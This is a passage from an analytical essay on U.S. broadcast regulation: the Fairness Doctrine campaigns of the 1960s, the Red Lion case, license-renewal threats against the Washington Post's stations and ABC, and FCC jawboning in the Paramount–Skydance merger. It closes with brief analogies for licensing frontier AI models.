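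The totals are hard to reconcile. Matzko, who draws on Phillips's report, gives 1,700 free broadcasts. If each lasted fifteen minutes, that would be 425 hours, about a quarter of Friendly's figure. Either way, there were far fewer replies than programs they answered. *The Repeal of the Fairness Doctrine and the Irony of Talk Radio* (Clogston, 2016) quotes a 1964 estimate of at least 6,600 right-wing broadcasts a week, so 1,700 replies would have equaled less than two days of them. If the campaign hurt conservative radio, it did so mainly by making stations nervous.

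Matzko thinks the Fairness Doctrine complaints badly hurt conservative broadcasters. The number of stations carrying McIntire's program fell from 398 in 1965 to 183 in 1967, and Matzko writes that nearly every conservative program lost between a third and a half of its outlets. He calls the complaint effort one of the most successful censorship campaigns in American history.

### Who directed it, and how much it mattered

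The recording and the memorandum are good evidence of what Kennedy and his allies wanted, but weaker evidence that the White House directed everything that followed. A column on Townhall, a conservative site, blames Lyndon Johnson for approving the 1964 campaign, but in the passage it quotes, Friendly only infers Johnson's approval from the involvement of two men with ties to him. Henry and his allies on the commission also had their own reasons to act. Samples and Matzko themselves describe them as idealists who believed that broadcasters had forgotten their duty to the public, a belief that would have made them receptive to the president's wishes without any order.

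The FCC applied the doctrine to cigarette commercials, making stations air the case against smoking, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 1968. Samples and Matzko therefore go too far when they write that the FCC enforced the strengthened rules in the 1960s only against stations with conservative programs.

Other historians doubt that the doctrine had much force. According to *Fairness Deregulated* (Myerson 2023), an undergraduate thesis, Julian Zelizer holds that conservative hosts ignored the rules without suffering for it, and Victor Pickard holds that the FCC had been growing more lenient since the late 1940s. On the Media reports that the FCC rarely enforced its fairness policies, but that the threat of enforcement alone often changed what stations did. Conservative broadcasters even raised money by publicizing the Reuther Memorandum as proof of persecution.

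Hendershot's *What's Fair on the Air?*, a history of four of these broadcasters, attributes their decline to the doctrine, the tax authorities and a more effective conservative movement. If the last of these mattered, some listeners may have left McIntire for better-run organizations. Bittle's New Republic review, *The Right's Reign on the Air Waves* (2020), notes Matzko's libertarian connections but still finds the facts "damning". Bittle is right about the intent, but the effect is harder to measure because the station counts conflict. In a 1984 letter to the FCC that Clogston cites, McIntire claimed 610 stations in July 1973, more than three times Matzko's figure for 1967 and well above his 1964 peak. McIntire was arguing against the doctrine and had a reason to exaggerate the harm it had done him. If his figure is accurate, he more than recovered while the doctrine was still in force.

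### Red Lion

On November 27, 1964, WGCB aired a fifteen-minute program by Billy James Hargis, an Oklahoma evangelist. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the defeated Republican candidate for president. He said a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook demanded free time to reply. The owner offered him the slot for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid. Cook complained to the FCC, which ordered the station to put him on whether he paid or not.

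The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in 1969, along with the new written rules, which another appeals court had struck down. The justices reasoned that because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, a license holder had no constitutional right to shut out everyone else, and the rights of viewers and listeners came first. Broadcasters warned that they would stop covering controversial subjects to avoid giving away airtime. The Court called this danger speculative and said the FCC could insist on coverage. But it said it would reconsider if experience showed that the rules were "reducing rather than enhancing" the coverage of public issues.

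The justices did not know how the case had started. The court record showed only a writer who wanted to defend his reputation, much as the Channel 10 record in Miami had shown only a respectable airline subsidiary. Hazlett and Sosa, relying on Friendly, report that the DNC had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance to make sure it was published. Its monitors had picked up the Hargis program, and its staff had helped Cook file his complaints. Most stations that carried Hargis then dropped him.

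Hazlett and Sosa present the case as part of an effort to silence Goldwater's supporters before the election. But Hargis spoke more than three weeks after Johnson won, so this complaint could not have influenced the vote. It is also unclear that the DNC's role should have changed the Court's decision. Hargis attacked Cook by name, and Cook would have had the same claim if he had heard the broadcast himself. The DNC's role is more relevant to the justices' confidence that a chilling effect was speculative, since Democratic officials had set out to produce one.

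Republicans used the doctrine too. After CBS gave the DNC time to answer President Nixon's speeches on Vietnam, the Republican National Committee demanded time to respond to the DNC. CBS refused, and the FCC, led by a former Republican national chairman, ruled for the Republicans. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned that decision in 1971, so in this case the courts checked the FCC. According to Samples and Matzko, the Nixon aide who planned the White House's complaints against broadcasters followed Kennedy's example. Nixon's men later threatened license renewals as well.

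### The station that lost its license

On the Media reports that only one radio station, McIntire's WXUR near Philadelphia, ever lost its license for breaking the fairness and public interest rules. WXUR broadcast attacks on the civil rights movement and on Jews. The FCC refused to renew its license after finding that it had consistently failed to air opposing views, had not followed the personal attack rule, and had misled the commission by breaking many of the promises in its application.

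The appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, but according to the White House file, the judges accepted only the last ground, misrepresentation. Two of them criticized the Fairness Doctrine in their opinions. WXUR went off the air in July 1973. The FCC therefore got the result it wanted without a ruling that a station could lose its license for one-sided programming alone.

The surviving ground, dishonesty, can cover much more than lying. If an applicant must promise balanced programs to get a license, then failing to air them counts as dishonesty, and a court can uphold the penalty without deciding whether the government may demand balance. An AI licensing law could work the same way if developers had to file safety plans. Being able to hold a company to its plan is a good reason to require one, but whoever decides what the plan must promise can then treat a breach of almost any requirement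 as dishonesty.

### What happened when the doctrine ended

By 1985 the FCC, under a chairman appointed by President Reagan, had concluded that the doctrine discouraged controversial programs. A station could meet its duty to cover controversial issues with a minimum of coverage, and every program beyond that exposed it to demands to air opposing views. For example, when the beverage industry prepared advertisements against a California referendum on recycling bottles, the measure's supporters wired 500 stations and demanded twice as much free time from any that ran them. Two-thirds of the stations refused the ads. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, because the stations were responding to a specific threat.

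Public opinion did not drive the repeal. Clogston counted 114 letters to the FCC in favor of keeping the doctrine and 29 in favor of repeal, and the doctrine's defenders included the ACLU, Mobil Oil and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan. In June 1987 Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into law, and in August the FCC abolished it by a vote of 4 to 0. The personal attack rule lasted until 2000. The FCC removed the last of the doctrine from its rules in 2011 (Pickard 2018, *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine*).

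Hazlett and Sosa used the repeal to test the claim that the doctrine had silenced speech. They took the main formats that stations reported to an industry yearbook from 1975 to 1995 and grouped news, talk and public affairs as "informational".

| Share of reported formats | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| AM, informational | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| AM, music | 90.8% | 51.7% |
| FM, informational | 4.6% | 7.4% |
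| FM, music | 89.8% | 79.6% |

The timing supports them. The informational share on AM was only about 6.7 percent in 1987, having grown by 0.2 percentage points a year before the repeal, and it grew by 2.6 points a year afterward. A 1981 deregulation that dropped the guidelines on how much news and public affairs programming radio stations should carry had little effect.

The main rival explanation is that AM stations needed something new to broadcast. Music sounds better on FM, which overtook AM in total listening in 1979, and talk filled the gap. Hazlett and Sosa's counts lend this some support, because AM formats that the Fairness Doctrine had not been holding back also grew. Spanish-language formats rose from 62 to 286 over the same twenty years, and sports, which did not appear in 1975, reached 325. But the move to FM doesn't explain why AM stations turned to talk in large numbers only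 after 1987, eight years after AM lost its lead.

Syndication fits the dates better. Bittle, drawing on the historian Brian Rosenwald, explains that Rush Limbaugh's national show began in 1988 and that small stations could get its three hours of popular programming free in return for a few minutes of advertising time. Limbaugh himself credited the repeal for talk radio's rise, according to Matzko (2020) in *Talk Radio Is Turning Millions of Americans Into Conservatives*. The explanations are compatible, because the free show would have been less of a bargain if stations had also had to air hours of free replies.

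The yearbook also added "news/talk" as a category in 1990. By 1995 it accounted for 854 of the 1,563 informational formats on AM, but some of those stations may have changed their label more than their programming. Pew Research Center, using another database, found about 360 news/talk stations in 1990 and more than 1,300 some years after 2000, so the growth was real, though the size of the jump after 1987 is uncertain. A better test would compare American AM stations with those in a country where music also moved to FM but the rules on balance stayed the same.

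The repeal probably did release a good deal of speech. But Hazlett and Sosa measured the amount of talk, and the doctrine was also supposed to ensure that listeners heard more than one side. On the Media found that 17 of the 20 most popular talk hosts were conservative and only one was progressive. Supporters can fairly say that the doctrine might have prevented this imbalance, and opponents can reply that it might have done so by keeping most of the shows off the air.

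### The complaint rules that remain

Two kinds of complaint outlived the doctrine. The first is that a station deliberately distorted the news. The FCC's policy requires evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an insider's testimony or an order to falsify a story, because commissioners would otherwise have to act as editors. A violation is therefore very hard to prove, but the FCC can open an inquiry much more easily, and nothing obliges it to finish one.

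The second concerns equal time for political candidates, which Congress wrote into law. If a station gives one candidate airtime, opponents for the same office can ask for the same opportunity. In 1959 Congress exempted news programs, including genuine news interviews, and in 2006 FCC staff extended the exemption to interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show*. In January 2026 the FCC warned that current talk shows might not qualify. It then began investigating ABC's *The View* for interviewing James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. The exemption depends on whether a program is really news and whether producers choose guests for partisan reasons, so an official who dislikes a show has wide discretion to rule against it.

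Complaints from the 2024 presidential election show how much depends on who chairs the FCC. A conservative legal group, the Center for American Rights, objected to ABC's moderation of a debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, to CBS's editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Harris, and to her appearance on NBC's *Saturday Night Live*. NBC had given Trump free airtime the day after that appearance. A fourth filing, from the other side, asked the FCC not to renew the license of a Fox station in Philadelphia because Fox News had broadcast false claims about the 2020 election.

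In January 2025, days before leaving office, the FCC's Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed all four filings, saying they tried to turn the agency's licensing power against free speech. Her successor, Brendan Carr, a Republican, took over on January 20. Within days the FCC revived the three complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC, saying it had dismissed them too early. It did not revive the Fox filing.

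Judged on the evidence, the FCC had at least as much reason to reopen the Fox case as the complaints about ABC and CBS. A Delaware judge had already found that Fox's statements about a voting machine company were false, while the complaints about ABC and CBS rested largely on disagreements with editorial choices. There is still a neutral argument for treating Fox differently, because the false claims had mostly run on its cable channel, which needs no FCC license, and the case against the station depended on its owner's character.

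Rosenworcel's record is also open to criticism, because her Democratic-led FCC left a conservative broadcaster's license under threat for about a year and a half before rejecting the Fox petition, which had been pending since 2023. Neither chair had to prove a violation to keep a complaint open, and a broadcaster with an open complaint had more to worry about the next time it needed the FCC's approval.

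## Threats to renewal: the Washington Post's stations and ABC

Every station eventually has to renew its license, and the FCC almost always approves. The White House Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) collected the figures in a briefing book for a bill on renewals. From 1934 to 1972 the FCC revoked or refused to renew 84 licenses and permits, about two a year. From fiscal 1962 to 1973 it sent 166 of 33,356 renewal applications to a hearing, or one in two hundred. In most of the 84 cases the FCC mainly alleged false statements to the agency, an unauthorized change of control or technical violations. Only about ten involved television stations. Congress has since made renewal easier, so an ordinary station today probably runs an even smaller risk.

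### Why rare refusals still worry owners

Those odds apply to a station that nobody has singled out. Martin Mayer, in a TV Guide series that the office reprinted, estimated that the owners of WPIX in New York had probably spent more than $1 million on a renewal contest that began in 1969 and was still going in 1973. If a hearing costs $1 million and one application in two hundred goes to a hearing, the average station's expected cost is $5,000 per renewal. An official who can choose which station gets the hearing can raise that station's expected cost to $1 million without refusing to renew its license.

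Rivals also had reason to gamble, because until 1996 they could apply for a channel whenever its license came up for renewal. A group in Philadelphia raised $400,000 to contest CBS's WCAU-TV, which Mayer thought would sell for about $60 million. Leaving aside the cost of equipping a station, the bid was worth making if its chance of success was better than one in 150. Other people sold protection, including one man who offered each television station in a Midwestern city a guarantee against petitions from black groups for $1,000 a month.

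Owners had also recently seen a station lose its license. In January 1969 the FCC refused to renew WHDH-TV in Boston, which belonged to the *Herald-Traveler* newspaper, and gave the channel to a group of challengers. The commissioners ruled that the station's record was average and that an average record earned no credit against a newcomer's promises. The case was unusual, since the FCC also blamed WHDH for private contacts with the commission's chairman during the original contest for the channel. But of the 84 losses on the office's list, it is the only one the FCC explained by saying that a rival was better.

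Competing applications for station licenses rose from one in fiscal 1968 to twelve in fiscal 1969. In 1970 the FCC tried to reassure owners by promising renewal to any station with a substantial record of service, but a federal appeals court rejected the policy. WHDH-TV lost its channel in March 1972, and its owner's newspaper did not survive the loss.

### Two stations out of thirty

Florida's television licenses came up for renewal at the start of 1973. Challengers applied for the channels of two of the state's roughly thirty stations, WPLG in Miami and WJXT in Jacksonville. The Washington Post Company owned both, and its newspaper was leading the reporting on the Watergate scandal. Talbot D'Alemberte, one of the company's lawyers, described the challenges in *A Rememberance of Courage* (2002), a tribute to the company's head, Katharine Graham.

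President Nixon had already predicted, on a White House tape later made public, that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems." He noted that it had a television license to renew and added that "the game has to be played awfully rough." Competing applications for the *Post*'s station licenses arrived between late December 1972 and early January 1973. Although the applicants talked about local control, D'Alemberte describes them as newly formed corporations with no experience in broadcasting and close political ties to Nixon and Vice President Spiro Agnew.

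If the challengers had picked two of the thirty stations at random, the chance of hitting both of the *Post*'s would have been one in 435. One neutral reason to pick them was that the *Post* was an out-of-state owner and the FCC gave credit for local ownership in comparative hearings. But that reason would have applied to any other Florida station with a distant owner, and nobody challenged those. The tapes are strong evidence that Nixon wanted the company to suffer at renewal. In the passages that D'Alemberte quotes, however, Nixon doesn't ask anyone to file, so the evidence that the White House helped organize the challengers is their political connections and the timing.

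Losing the Miami license would have wiped out most of the $20 million the company paid for the station in 1969, since used cameras and transmitters would fetch little. D'Alemberte calls the legal fees substantial but gives no figure. The company's shares fell from $38 to $16 or $17 in the months after the challenges. The whole stock market was falling in 1973, so the challenges can't account for all of that drop, but the shares lost more than half their value while the company's licenses were still in force.

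Graham refused to compromise with the challengers and objected even to paying their legal fees, which was the usual way to settle such a case. The company spent more on the stations' news coverage, and she met community leaders in Miami to argue for its ownership. The challengers eventually gave up, and the FCC renewed both licenses.

D'Alemberte gives credit to the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, a former chairman of the Republican Party. Nixon wanted the FCC to make trouble for the *Post*, but the agency, led by a member of his own party, renewed the licenses of the *Post*'s stations. This counts as a safeguard that worked, though the evidence would be stronger if the challengers had not withdrawn, because the commissioners never had to choose between them and the *Post*.

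### Whitehead's offer to station owners

While the *Post* was defending its licenses, the administration was offering broadcasters more security. Clay Whitehead, the director of the Office of Telecommunications Policy, announced a renewal bill in December 1972 and sent it to Congress on March 13, 1973. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, he called renewal "the pressure point of the system" and argued that the threat of losing a license affected a station throughout the license term.

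The bill would have lengthened license terms from three years to five. It would also have ended the automatic comparative hearing and required challengers to show first that the existing owner had failed the renewal test. It would have barred the FCC from judging programs by quotas or set categories. Because the new procedure covered applications already pending, it would have helped the *Post* against its challengers.

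But Mayer reported that in the speech announcing the bill, Whitehead also warned owners that they could lose their licenses if they did not balance the "ideological plugola" coming from New York. Plugola was the industry's word for hidden on-air advertising, and Whitehead applied it to the networks' news. Local owners had no control over the networks' newsrooms, but they could complain to the networks or drop their programs. The speech gave them a reason to pressure the networks on the administration's behalf.

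The bill's renewal test was consistent with this warning. It would have required an owner to make a good-faith effort to serve local needs and to give reasonable opportunity for conflicting views. The FCC had been judging complaints about conflicting views one by one, but under the bill it would have judged that requirement mainly by a station's whole record at renewal. This would have spared stations many small disputes over the Fairness Doctrine, but it would also have made the judgment about balance part of the one decision that could put a station out of business.

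### What Congress changed

Congress did not pass Whitehead's bill but later adopted its two main ideas. License terms had been getting longer since 1928, and with each extension stations had to ask for approval less often.

| Period | Normal license term | Renewals in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| From 1928 | 3 months | 96 |
| Some early FCC renewals | 6 months | 48 |
| Until 1981 | 3 years | 8 |
| 1981 to 1996, television | 5 years | About 5 |
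| 1981 to 1996, radio | 7 years | About 3 |
| Since 1996 | 8 years | 3 |

In 1996 Congress also ended competing applications at renewal. The FCC may no longer consider whether somebody else would run the station better, and it can accept other applications only after it has refused to renew the existing owner's license. Section 309(k) of the Communications Act now requires the FCC to renew a license if the station has served the public interest, the licensee has committed no serious violations of the law or the FCC's rules, and any lesser violations do not add up to a pattern of abuse. If the FCC cannot make those findings, it must hold a hearing before it can refuse renewal.

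The second and third parts give an owner something definite to rely on, because the FCC has to identify violations, but the first part repeats the old public interest standard.

Even with longer terms, a station could have to defend its license early. An FCC rule, which dates in its present form from 1979, lets the agency call for a renewal application at any time if it considers the application "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". Whitehead's staff had pointed out in 1973 that longer terms would not weaken the FCC's power to demand early renewal. Government lawyers acknowledge in a court brief, the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), that the agency had used the rule on broadcasters only once in recent decades.

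### The order to ABC

On April 28, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau used the rule against all eight television stations that ABC owns, giving them thirty days to apply for renewal. The stations, in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia, San Francisco, Houston, Fresno and Durham, had not been due for renewal until between 2028 and 2031, as 560 The Answer's *ABC stations call FCC's early call for license renewal 'unconstitutional'* reported. The bureau's stated reason was an investigation into whether Disney, ABC's parent company, had discriminated by race or sex in hiring, promotion and pay through its diversity programs.

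Carr, the FCC's chairman, had notified Disney of that investigation more than a year earlier, on March 27, 2025. Staff sent written questions in June 2025 and February 2026, and Disney answered the second set on April 21, 2026, a week before the order. The staff thought the answers were badly incomplete, largely because Disney had limited them to the eight stations when the FCC wanted documents from the wider company.

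Over the same period ABC repeatedly angered the administration. Carr criticized the talk show *The View* in July 2025 and the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel that September, when ABC briefly took Kimmel off the air. In April 2026 another Kimmel joke infuriated President Trump, who called for his firing. ABC (2026) stresses in its complaint that the order came the day after Trump objected to Kimmel's comments. In a statement on the FCC's website, Gomez, the Democratic commissioner, called the order politically motivated and told media companies that "no amount of capitulation" would protect them.

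ABC applied for renewal on May 28. Conservative groups petitioned the FCC to refuse, and two of their petitions dealt with Disney's diversity programs. More than 150,000 people sent short comments, most of them supporting the stations, after the stations ran commercials asking viewers to write in.

On July 16, ABC declined to broadcast a prime-time address by the president and carried it only on its streaming service. Trump and Carr criticized the decision, and Carr said broadcasters should be carrying the speech. Whatever the reason for the April order, Carr was now objecting to an editorial choice by ABC while he had all eight of its licenses under review. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal defense group for journalists, argued in comments to the FCC that the circumstances pointed to retaliation for ABC's programs.

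ABC and Disney sued on August 18. They asked a federal district court in Washington to halt the review and to bar the FCC from threatening them over their programs.

### The FCC's defense

The government mainly argued that ABC had sued too early and in the wrong court. By law, appeals from FCC licensing orders go to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the FCC had not yet decided anything that ABC could appeal. If the agency delayed too long, the government argued, ABC could ask the appeals court to order a decision.

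That remedy would have been weak here. The FCC cannot grant a renewal before the last thirty days of a license, so leaving an application open until then could hardly count as unreasonable delay. For some of the eight stations, that would have meant waiting until 2031.

The government argued that the dates weighed against retaliation. An investigation that began in March 2025 could not have been a response to remarks Carr made months later. Disney's unsatisfactory answers arrived a week before the order, which could explain its timing. Carr had talked about using early renewals in March 2026, before the Kimmel joke, and on April 27 the FCC had called in the licenses of another company, Bridge News. The government also argued that early renewal would help the investigation, because it let the public submit evidence and could lead to a hearing with wider access to documents.

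These points are reasonable, but most of them explain why the FCC was investigating Disney. ABC's claim was about why the agency moved from written questions to the licenses of all eight stations when it did. The cause could have been Disney's reply of April 21, as the FCC maintained, or the president's demand of April 27, as ABC maintained. The timing of the FCC's objections to the reply weakens its explanation. Its staff did not set them out until May 15, in an eleven-page document sent to Disney's lawyers seventeen days after the order. An agency that wanted missing documents would normally list them before resorting to a tool it had hardly used in decades.

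In the Fox case, the FCC treated the Philadelphia station separately from the cable network under the same owner, but with Disney it wanted records from across the company. There is a neutral reason for the difference. A company-wide hiring policy can apply to a station's own staff, while the FCC found no evidence that the Philadelphia station had aired the cable programs. But officials who can decide how much of a company's conduct to consider have another way to favor one owner over another.

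The government's last argument was that ABC had suffered little harm. Its stations could keep broadcasting throughout the review, any hearing and any appeal. Disney had revenue of $94.4 billion in its 2025 fiscal year and could afford lawyers. Kimmel and *The View* were still on the air, and ABC had waited 112 days to sue. ABC's evidence of harm included a sworn statement from a Disney in-house lawyer that *The View* had become more cautious about inviting political candidates and had passed over several. The government answered that ABC could not credibly blame the early renewals for that, and that halting them would not end the FCC's separate equal-time inquiry into the show. The two pressures are hard to separate because the FCC was both conducting the inquiry and deciding on the licenses.

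### The injunction

On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee, refused to dismiss the case and ordered the FCC to stop the early review while the lawsuit continues. "This is not a close case," she wrote (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, Associated Press, 2026).

A retaliation claim requires that the First Amendment protect the speech, that the official response be serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech have caused the response. Causation is the hardest to prove, since the plaintiff has to show that the official would not have acted without the speech. *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, TheWrap, 2026) reports that AliKhan found substantial evidence that the FCC had ordered the early review to retaliate against ABC.

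In deciding whether the FCC's actions would deter ABC, Judge AliKhan considered the size of the threat, whereas the government had considered the size of the company. Because ABC could lose its licenses, she wrote, early renewal proceedings "create a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" (quoted in Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026). Even a very small chance of losing a license can therefore support a claim if an official has deliberately increased that chance. She also held that a campaign of retaliation was an irreparable injury in itself, which answered the argument that ABC was still on the air.

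The judge refused ABC's request to bar "any actions, formal or informal", meant to coerce its editorial decisions, because ABC had not specified what threats it feared beyond the renewal proceedings. Carr can still criticize the network, and the FCC can continue both the discrimination investigation and its inquiry into *The View*, which ABC had not asked the court to stop.

The FCC called the ruling "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said it expected to win the case. The government can still appeal, and its best argument is probably that ABC went to the wrong court. If that argument succeeded, a broadcaster in ABC's position would have to wait for a final decision that might be years away.

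### How the two cases compare

| | *Post* stations, 1973 | ABC stations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Private applicants with Republican ties | The FCC itself |
| Stated reason | Local control | Possible job discrimination |
| How long it lasted | Months at least, and similar contests ran for years | 211 days from the order to the injunction |
| Cost to the owner | Legal fees, and a share price that fell by more than half in a weak market | Legal fees, and more caution about inviting candidates |
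| What ended it | The challengers gave up and the FCC renewed | A judge's temporary order |

Congress's 1996 reforms would have stopped the 1973 challenges, because no outsider could have applied for the *Post*'s channels. They did not protect ABC, because the FCC could still challenge a station's license itself.

The *Post*'s challengers also had to persuade an agency whose chairman had no part in their effort. In 2026 the chairman led the pressure on ABC, so the network had no independent official at the FCC to rely on and needed a court. The court acted within 99 days of the lawsuit, which was quick compared with the earlier contests, but the order had already been in force for almost four months when ABC sued.

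In both cases the owner was rich enough to fight and did so publicly. Owners who respond to a threat by dropping a guest or softening a story don't file lawsuits, and nobody counts them. Resistance therefore probably succeeds less often than the recorded cases suggest.

### Calling an AI model back for review

A licensing body for frontier models would have to decide how long its approvals last and when it may reopen them. The case for early review is much stronger for models than for television stations, whose signals do not become more dangerous with age. Somebody may find a way around a model's safeguards a month after release, and waiting for the scheduled renewal could then be disastrous.

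ABC's experience suggests some limits on the power to order an early review. The law could list what justifies one, such as a serious incident, a failed safety test or a demonstrated way around the safeguards. It could require officials to state their evidence in writing before they give the order. In ABC's case, the FCC's staff did not do so until more than two weeks after the order. The law could also set a deadline after which a model's approval stands unless the licensing body has made a finding against the model.

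ABC's stations stayed on the air throughout the FCC's review, and even a refusal to renew their licenses would not have taken effect until the appeals were over. It would be difficult to give AI developers the same protection, because a law that let a dangerous model stay on sale for that long would defeat its purpose. But if opening a review automatically suspended sales, an official could do more damage to a developer that way than the FCC did to ABC in seven months. Congress could let the licensing body suspend a model for a few days on its own authority and require it to convince a judge before extending the suspension. For less urgent concerns, the developer could keep selling the model during the review.

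## Pressure without a formal decision: threats and merger approvals

ABC could win an injunction in 2026 partly because the FCC had put its demand for early renewals in a written order. Officials can also press a private party, such as a broadcaster, by threat or request without a formal order, which is called jawboning. An FCC chairman can do it in a speech, a phone call or a podcast interview, and most of the safeguards in broadcasting law don't apply. The other commissioners don't vote, nobody has to produce evidence, and a court has no order to review. The chairman can later describe the threat as a personal opinion.

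### When it pays to give way

A company that receives such a demand has to compare the cost of complying, *C*, with the expected cost of refusing. Refusing raises the chance of punishment by *p*, the punishment would cost *L*, and refusing also delays something the company needs, at a cost of *D*. Complying is cheaper when *C* < *p* × *L* + *D*.

Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million from a merger that the FCC must approve, and officials have let it know they dislike its news program. (All the numbers are invented.) Settling a lawsuit and hiring a newsroom monitor would satisfy them and cost $20 million. The company thinks refusing would raise the chance of rejection by two percentage points. Each month of waiting costs it $5 million in financing charges, departing staff and postponed plans.

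| What officials can do if the company refuses | Risk of rejection (*p* × *L*) | Delay (*D*) | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the merger, but only by a fixed date | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | Refuse |
| Delay for six months, but not reject | $0 | $30 million | $30 million | Comply |
| Both | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million | Comply |

Delay alone is enough once it lasts more than four months, and a few extra months look normal in a large deal.

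The formula can understate the harm of complying, because officials may make further demands and reporters may leave. Katharine Graham evidently thought that giving in would hurt the *Post* more than its legal fees would. The company also has to guess *p*, and a chairman can raise that guess with one remark.

### Transcripts and the family hour

Dean Burch, whose FCC later renewed the *Post*'s licenses, had started his term as chairman less admirably. Soon after President Nixon's speech on Vietnam in November 1969, Burch personally asked the three networks for immediate transcripts of the discussions they had broadcast after it. Time's *Activist at the FCC?* pointed out that the FCC would have received the transcripts within thirty days anyway, so the request did little more than get the networks' attention. Burch then praised Vice President Agnew's attack on network news. According to Barrett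 in *Survey of Broadcast Journalism 1969–1970*, the networks knew what was coming when they gave Agnew their evening news time for that speech.

Nobody has shown that Burch's request changed a broadcast. The networks could have carried Agnew's speech simply because it was news. On November 21, the CBS Evening News' *Federal Communications Commission / Fairness Doctrine* (1969) reported that the FCC had cleared the networks' commentary on Nixon. Reason quotes a memo from the Nixon aide Charles Colson, who visited the networks in this period and boasted that "ABC will do anything we want." Colson had a motive to impress the president, and his boast is better evidence of how the executives treated him than of what they broadcast.

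The evidence is much better for the "family viewing" policy of 1975. In 1974 the Democratic-controlled House Appropriations Committee told the FCC to report on what it was doing to protect children from televised violence and obscenity, and hinted at "punitive action" if the agency did nothing. Burch's successor, Richard Wiley, doubted that the FCC could lawfully regulate such programs and pressed the industry to regulate them itself. Judge Sneed's 1979 appeals opinion in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.* lists five meetings with industry representatives, three speeches and several phone calls between October 1974 and April 1975. In one speech Wiley warned that the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it". Meanwhile his staff kept drafting formal proposals, and the trade press reported this.

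In April 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters announced the policy, under which its members would keep programs unsuitable for a family audience out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. Writers and producers sued, including the company behind *All in the Family*. After weeks of testimony, the trial judge found in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (Ferguson, 1976) that Wiley's threats were a "crucial, necessary, and indispensable cause" of the policy. He could compare what executives said in court with what they had written at the time, which is rarely possible in a jawboning case.

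Ferguson also found that CBS's president, Arthur Taylor, was sincerely worried about violence but would not commit CBS unless its competitors were bound too. Wiley's threats brought the competitors in. Jawboning can therefore work partly because a company under pressure wants its rivals pressured too.

The plaintiffs gained very little from these findings. Ferguson ruled that the threats violated the First Amendment, but the government was immune from paying damages, so he could award damages only against the networks and their trade association, the parties Wiley had threatened. He also refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back to its old hour. In 1979 the appeals court threw out the judgment. Sneed had doubts about Ferguson's finding on causation, noted that jawboning "has long been in use in government generally", and wanted the FCC to consider the claims first. The writers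 therefore had to take their complaint to the agency they were accusing, which had maintained throughout that Wiley acted on his own.

### Paramount and Skydance

Paramount, which owned CBS, needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger with Skydance Media, the film company run by David Ellison. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the agency accepted the applications on September 6, 2024, and approved them on July 24, 2025, 321 days later. Some of the delay was routine, because the companies changed their voting arrangements in October and the FCC had to open a second round of comments. But that round ended in mid-January, more than six months before the decision.

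During those months Donald Trump was suing CBS over its editing of the Kamala Harris interview on *60 Minutes*, and the FCC had reopened a complaint about the same interview. Engadget's *FCC approves Skydance's $8 billion Paramount acquisition* reported that Paramount agreed in early July to pay $16 million to settle the lawsuit. On July 22 Skydance promised Carr in a letter that CBS's reporting would be unbiased, that its programs would reflect viewpoints across the political spectrum and that the company would have no diversity programs. It also promised to employ an ombudsman for at least two years to evaluate complaints of bias. Two days later the commission approved the merger two to one.

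In January the companies had told the FCC that any condition about CBS's viewpoints would amount to an attack on the First Amendment. The Center for American Rights, which had filed the complaint about the interview, replied with a list of requested measures that included an ombudsman. The FCC ruled the Center's petition defective because its lawyers had never served it on the companies, but the Center still got several of the things it had asked for.

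In its decision approving the Skydance merger, the FCC told labor unions that the First Amendment and section 326 barred it from requiring a minimum amount of union-made programming. Yet in the same decision it counted Skydance's voluntary promise of fair and unbiased news in the merger's favor. An agency can therefore obtain a promise it could not lawfully demand, as long as the company offers it while waiting for approval. The FCC described its approval as "not conditional" in a footnote but granted it "subject to the commitments contained herein".

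The link between these promises and the approval is well documented. In a statement published by CBS News, Carr welcomed Skydance's commitment to "significant changes" at CBS. The evidence linking the $16 million settlement to the approval is its timing. The FCC called Trump's lawsuit unrelated to its review. In her short dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) accused the agency of using its power to press Paramount into settling, but she offered no evidence beyond the sequence of events. Paramount also had ordinary reasons to avoid a trial. But $16 million is 0.2 percent of the $8 billion deal, so if further delay would have cost even 1 percent of the deal's value, settling cost a fifth as much as waiting would have.

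Project Rise Partners, which also wanted to buy Paramount, cited press reports that Skydance's choice for president of the new company had pushed CBS to settle a complaint. Skydance denied interfering, and the FCC dismissed the allegation because news reports alone were not enough. The FCC did not hold a hearing, which could have put the people involved under oath.

The FCC defended the ombudsman by noting that, under Democratic leadership, it had accepted a similar arrangement in the Comcast-NBC Universal merger. That is a fair precedent for the ombudsman, although the president was not suing NBC at the time. The FCC kept the complaint about the Harris interview open after approving the Paramount merger.

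### Jimmy Kimmel and the Iran war

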